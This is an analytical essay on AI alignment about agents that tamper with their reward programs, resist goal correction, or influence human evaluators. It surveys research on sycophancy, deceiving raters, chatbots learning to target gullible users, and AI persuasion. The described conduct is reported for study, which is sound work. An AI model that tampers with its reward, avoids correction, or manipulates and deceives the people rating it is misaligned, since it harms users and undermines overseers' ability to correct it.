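An agent that knows its goal will change may try to prevent the change. Whether it does so depends on how it plans, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show with a small example. An agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the program that calculates its reward wrongly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on squares that change the program directly. Three designs behave differently:

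- A standard agent, which maximises the reward it will actually receive, changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
- An agent that scores the future with its current program, and takes coming corrections into account, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that scores the future with its current program, but plans as if no correction will ever come, has no reason to avoid the user. It passes the user, who corrects the program, and it collects diamonds as intended.

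Scoring the future with the current program is the same idea as Hibbard's current-values rule. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for agents that could rewrite their own code. The example shows that this idea alone does not make an agent accept correction. An agent that foresees the change will protect its current goal, because otherwise its later self would work towards something else.

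The same difference arises when the goal comes from evaluators. Suppose today's evaluators rate P at 0.60 and Q at 0.55, but a public debate will soon change people's minds, and the agent will switch to Q at its next update. The agent could suppress the debate, and today's evaluators would rate P without the debate at 0.59. An agent that anticipates the update suppresses the debate, because allowing it leads to Q and a rating of about 0.55. An agent that ignores the update expects P either way, so it allows the debate, because 0.60 is higher than 0.59.

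Hibbard's basic agent ignores future updates when it plans, because its equations apply today's ratings to every later step. It may therefore waste years on a project that it will abandon or reverse after the next update. In the grid, such an agent may push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

His later design could predict updates, so it has a filter against actions that make people rate the same events higher. The filter would block the plan to make Cara love P but not the suppression of the debate, because if the agent keeps everyone's values from changing, people give identical ratings before and after the action.

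### People's values affect the world

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which ignores updates has no reason to influence its reward program if the program scores only the state of the world and is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. Software inside a machine might be private, but the values of human evaluators are not, because people vote, work and protest according to what they value. Such an agent still gains nothing by altering Cara to change its own later goal, but it can gain by altering her so that she stops campaigning, which is the case where Ann and Ben benefit.

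*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) makes a similar objection about systems that choose what people see on social media. A fixed formula that counts clicks or likes determines the reward. The user's opinions are part of the environment because they determine whether she clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose several remedies that assume the hidden quantity the agent might tamper with does not affect what happens next, but a user's opinions do. In a small simulation in the paper, a recommender learned to polarise left- and right-leaning users so that they would click more later.

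In theory, a recommender system could also follow a current-values rule. It would model each user's tastes at the start and score its recommendations by what the model predicts she will like, not by what she clicks. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user who becomes interested in politics on her own would still see hardly any political content. To update the model safely, designers would need to separate changes the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway, and nobody yet knows how to do this well.

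### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Ideally, an agent would plan for changes in people's values without trying to shape them. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) explained that this is hard because an agent's current values affect how willing it is to learn new ones, and may lead it to manipulate the learning. He found a full solution for agents that work with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, but warned that this may be too restrictive.

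Dewey had proposed an agent of that kind. According to the forum post *value learners and wireheading*, it scores each future it could bring about using the probabilities it would hold if that future happened. The post illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to your home or your workplace. The drone could learn where you are and go there, or it could make its task easier by persuading you to go home because home is nearer. Scoring by later beliefs could reward both equally.

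In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) make this distinction precise for an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. The learning is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probability. The learning is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not affect.

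In their example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. Banking is easier and earns the child a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1.

| What the child knows beforehand | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable: asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Influenceable but not riggable: the chance of "banker" is a half whichever parent the child asks, but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides the answer |
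| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable: the child picks a career by picking a parent |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother. If asking her deducts 1 point whatever the career, and asking the father deducts nothing, the child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the mother wastes a point whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if we suitably reassign the reward functions it might learn.

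A child may also avoid asking its parents which career to pursue. Suppose the child knows that both would say "doctor". Until the child asks, each career has a weight of 0.5, so aiming for banking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. Asking would make banking worth nothing and leave only the 1 point from medicine, so the child never asks. An agent that took its own future updates into account when planning could avoid consulting evaluators for the same reason.

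If an agent periodically relearns people's values, the process is riggable, because the agent can affect what it will find. Armstrong and colleagues suggest making such a process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn from a hypothetical situation. Suppose an agent is instructed to maximise whatever reward function someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. This is riggable, since the agent can write the reward function itself. The instruction becomes uninfluenceable if it refers instead to what someone *would* have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what people would otherwise have written.

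Applied to Hibbard's design, this approach would have the agent average the ratings people would have given in a world without it. This might work for a few months. After several decades, people in the hypothetical world would have lived quite different lives from real people, and some real people would not exist there. The agent would also do nothing to improve people's judgment, since any improvement it made would be missing from the hypothetical world.

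Everitt and colleagues also warn that even an agent with uninfluenceable learning has a reason to seek more information about what people want, and might forcibly interrogate them to get it. It may also ignore a genuine correction that it judges uninformative. They suggest that an agent with uninfluenceable learning should also ignore possible changes to the learning method itself, so that people can replace the method if it starts to cause problems.

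### Which version of a person counts?

All these proposals have to decide which of a person's evaluations count when their values change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an everyday example. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger, so the assistant has to override either her earlier instruction or her later one.

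To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematical model of an agent's decisions, in which the agent takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed function gives the reward. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as s, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can have many different rewards. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

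In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown more at 100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total from influencing him is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Converting him therefore gives the system a higher total than doing nothing over any period longer than two steps.

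Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which one action changes a person permanently. If some policy can get a higher long-run average score from the changed person than any policy can get from the unchanged one, then an agent that adds up the scores she gives at each step will change her, as long as it plans far enough ahead. Hibbard wants his agent to value the distant future almost as much as the present, so under equation 7.7 it would accept a large one-time drop in scores to make people easier to please.

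Having the agent plan only a short way ahead does not solve the problem. Clickbait gets an immediate click but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Hibbard's current-values rule corresponds to scoring everything by the values Bob has in his initial state. This works well if Bob starts out in his natural state, because the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, it will keep him that way. If he drifts back to his natural state, the system will convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They add that retraining the system on his latest views may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask the system to keep doing what it is doing.

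An agent that serves people's initial values can even lead them to abandon those values. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life of poetry. He comes to hate it and scores it at −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

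Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could maximise:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Ignores earlier evaluations, so it gives even more reason to influence people |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, and sometimes change away from the initial values |
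| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | Does not help people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must not affect how values change | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Less capable, and some influence pays immediately |
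| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach | May allow only inaction |

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, lets the agent follow a policy only if every reachable version of the person thinks it at least as good as the agent doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that is Pareto-optimal for these versions. Each version of Bob therefore has the veto that Cara lacks under an average. But the two Bobs disagree so sharply that only inaction passes. With eight billion evaluators and every version of each, it is hard to think of any significant action that would pass.

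These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They are tiny models with invented scores, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that changing the story behind the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. A system that coaxes a nervous patient through the first weeks of therapy could have the same scores as the one that converts Bob. So we can't distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation by the equations alone. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

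They also suggest letting people evaluate the change from one set of values to another, as well as the outcomes before and after it. Hibbard's evaluators could do something similar if the agent showed them how the people in a future had come to hold their values. A model human could then give a low rating to a contented population that the agent had drugged, and a higher rating to one that had reached the same views by arguing. Cara could object to what the agent had done to her even if her future self seemed happy, although Ann's and Ben's ratings could still outweigh hers.

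Training on pooled human feedback lacks even the protection of judging responses by the values annotators held before reading them. Annotators judge a response after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues compare the usual method to the final-reward objective. A response that flatters an annotator or hides its mistakes has already influenced her by the time she judges it.

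## Evidence that systems trained on human approval influence their evaluators

Researchers can use language models trained on human feedback to test whether systems that gain from approval influence the people who give it. A model can please evaluators by telling them what they like to hear, deceive them so that an outcome looks better than it is, or change what they value (evaluator alteration). There is strong evidence that models please evaluators, weaker evidence that they deceive them, and very little evidence on whether they change evaluators' values. Averaging over many people prevents some of this influence, but only under certain conditions.

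### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the user. Most of their experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. The researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then repeated the process with the new version.

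| Task | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish | Pleasing |
| Booking travel | Not admitting that a booking had failed, which users could not see | To claim success, or to talk users out of the trip | Deceiving |
| Advice | Users trying something harmful, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks | Deceiving, to change what users do |
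| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views | Pleasing |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments did not test for lasting changes in values, since each conversation had only one or two exchanges.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with a mixed population. Users whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest were independent and did not. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when it was not told outright that a user was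 gullible.

Two remedies worked only partly. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but the therapy chatbot stayed harmful even when these made up 75 per cent of the data. It did score better on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

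Ordinary tests for flattery and toxic language were little help. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained therapy chatbot scored about the same on them as the original model. The users were simulated, so the study shows what training on such ratings can produce, but not how often real people give them.

### Why a few susceptible people are enough

Suppose 20 of 1,000 evaluators would raise their ratings from 0.4 to 0.9 if the chatbot encouraged a bad habit, while the other 980 would each lower theirs by h. If the chatbot treats everybody alike, encouragement changes the mean by

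0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × h,

so it pays only if h is below about 0.01. But a chatbot that can recognise the 20 will encourage only them. The other 980 ratings then stay the same, h is 0, and the mean rises by 0.01. Adding more unaffected people makes this gain smaller but never turns it into a loss. Training will still favour the behaviour, unless the gain is so small that random variation hides it.

A concave transformation could make the problem worse, because susceptible people may well be unhappy and their gains would then count for more.

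Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can only use tactics that work on average across all annotators. But a user's messages reveal a lot about her. Hibbard's agent would have a detailed model of each evaluator, so it could target individuals more precisely than a chatbot could.

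His design does have a different protection, because its evaluators rate futures instead of replies. A model human who visits a future in which she has relapsed, or has no plane ticket, can give that future a low rating no matter how pleasant the conversation was.

### Ratings from real users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

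The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and its use of newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial on its own, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

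User approval also helped the update pass its final checks. A small group of users tried the new version before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. Asking more users would probably not have helped if many of them also liked being agreed with. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

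*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test by Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

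The version with the largest weight received 28 per cent more hearts than the version with none. Its tone became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent, and it learned to say goodbye too early because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn.

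Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28 per cent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The reward model treated every message without a heart as a 0, whether the user was indifferent or annoyed. People who disliked the new tone therefore could not cancel out those who loved it, just as the 980 unaffected evaluators could not cancel out the 20.

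Both companies' chatbots pleased their users. Neither case shows that a chatbot changed what users valued.

### How much flattery comes from raters

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether human ratings are the main cause of flattery. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Separate tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image.

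Most of the flattery was already present before preference training, in which models learn from preferences between responses. After the earlier stage, in which a model learns from example answers, every flattery score was at least 92 per cent of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged.

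This makes it unlikely that raters are the main source of flattery in these three models, so a fairer way of combining ratings would leave much of the flattery in place. User ratings could still have caused the flattery in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI added a new signal from its users to a model that was already trained.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tests for a preference for agreement in three sets of human judgments, which bears on whether a broader pool of raters helps. The gap in the next table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column covers only mistaken claims about morality or relationships, where a good response would disagree.

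| Dataset | Who judged | Overall gap | Gap for mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The most diverse pool showed almost no overall preference for agreement, and slightly preferred disagreement with mistaken moral claims. This is the best evidence here for averaging over many kinds of people. But the datasets also differ in their questions, responses and instructions to raters, so diversity may not explain the result. In Community Alignment, the two responses were equally agreeable in about 70 per cent of comparisons, which gave raters less chance to show a preference.

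A broad pool of evaluators may also lose its benefit when the model has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before their question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Flattery can satisfy people on opposite sides of a dispute. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models took the side of whoever was asking in 48 per cent of moral conflicts. If Ann and Ben quarrel and a model tells each that the other was at fault, both may rate their answers highly, which would raise the average even though the answers contradict each other.

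### Convincing raters that wrong answers are right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage while they did so. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

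People approved the models' work more often after the models were trained, by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 for programs, but the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the question task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

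If training has this effect, adding evaluators can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. Suppose 101 evaluators judge a wrong answer independently. If each has a 41 per cent chance of accepting it, a majority will accept it only about 3 per cent of the time. If each has a 65 per cent chance, a majority will almost always accept it. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, but voting still corrects only the errors that fool a minority of evaluators.

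Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri found serious faults in the experiment in their ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent of questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never received the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could increase its reward mainly by sounding correct.

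They repeated one version of the question task with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe. They accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

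The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They may still be relevant when neither the model nor its evaluators can check the facts, because feedback can then reward only persuasiveness. A modeled human who briefly visits an unfamiliar future could be in that position.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win sales, votes and attention from simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The audience's combined approval did not keep the models honest, but real customers and voters may be harder to fool.

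### How far AI can move opinion

An agent that wanted to change its evaluators would need to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by giving information.

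The models moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the proposals, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After further coaching, they were still less persuasive than the models, except when the models had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did.

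The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when limited to human speed and length. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly didn't notice the inaccuracies. Deception may therefore explain some of the change in opinion.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by 7 pence, compared with an unrelated conversation. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. In the policy experiments, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

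People in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

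Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. The single open conversation changed support by 21 points.

The covertly persuasive chatbot had few opportunities to influence users. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw it mentioned. Even among users who did receive its arguments, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

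On a scale from 0 to 1, the covert campaign moved the average user's opinion by about 0.01 and the open conversation by about 0.12. If everyone's ratings of future Q rose by 0.12, the agent would choose Q over future P, and averaging would not dilute the shift. In the experiment, however, the chatbot argued against each user's view, so supporters and opponents moved in opposite directions, and averaging their opinions would cancel some of the change.

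Users may leave a commercial chatbot that tries too hard to influence them, but people may have no way to leave an agent that controls much of the world. The agent's influence also wouldn't need to last if it could talk to people shortly before each update of their values.

Both studies show that AI can change people's attitudes, and Hackenburg and colleagues also show a change in behaviour. But researchers told the models to persuade, so neither study shows that training on approval leads a model to persuade people without being told to. A change in someone's view of a policy also doesn't mean that her values have changed. She may have the same values but new beliefs, true or false, about what the policy would do.

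### Values and regret

The closest evidence on values comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for three risks: that users would adopt false beliefs, hand over their moral judgments to the model, or act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common risk, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

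The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where harm seemed to have happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those whose moral judgments or actions had departed from their own values gave much lower ratings, often with signs of regret. One user said of a message the model had drafted, "it wasn't me".

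People have some protection against influence they later regret, because they can rate it lower. But regret may come too late if training uses immediate reactions, and someone whose values have changed completely may feel none. Handing over a moral judgment is also different from acquiring new values. These data can't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would discourage such replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke them, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected responses were about as likely to carry these risks as randomly picked ones, so the reward model neither strongly encouraged the risks nor reliably filtered them out.
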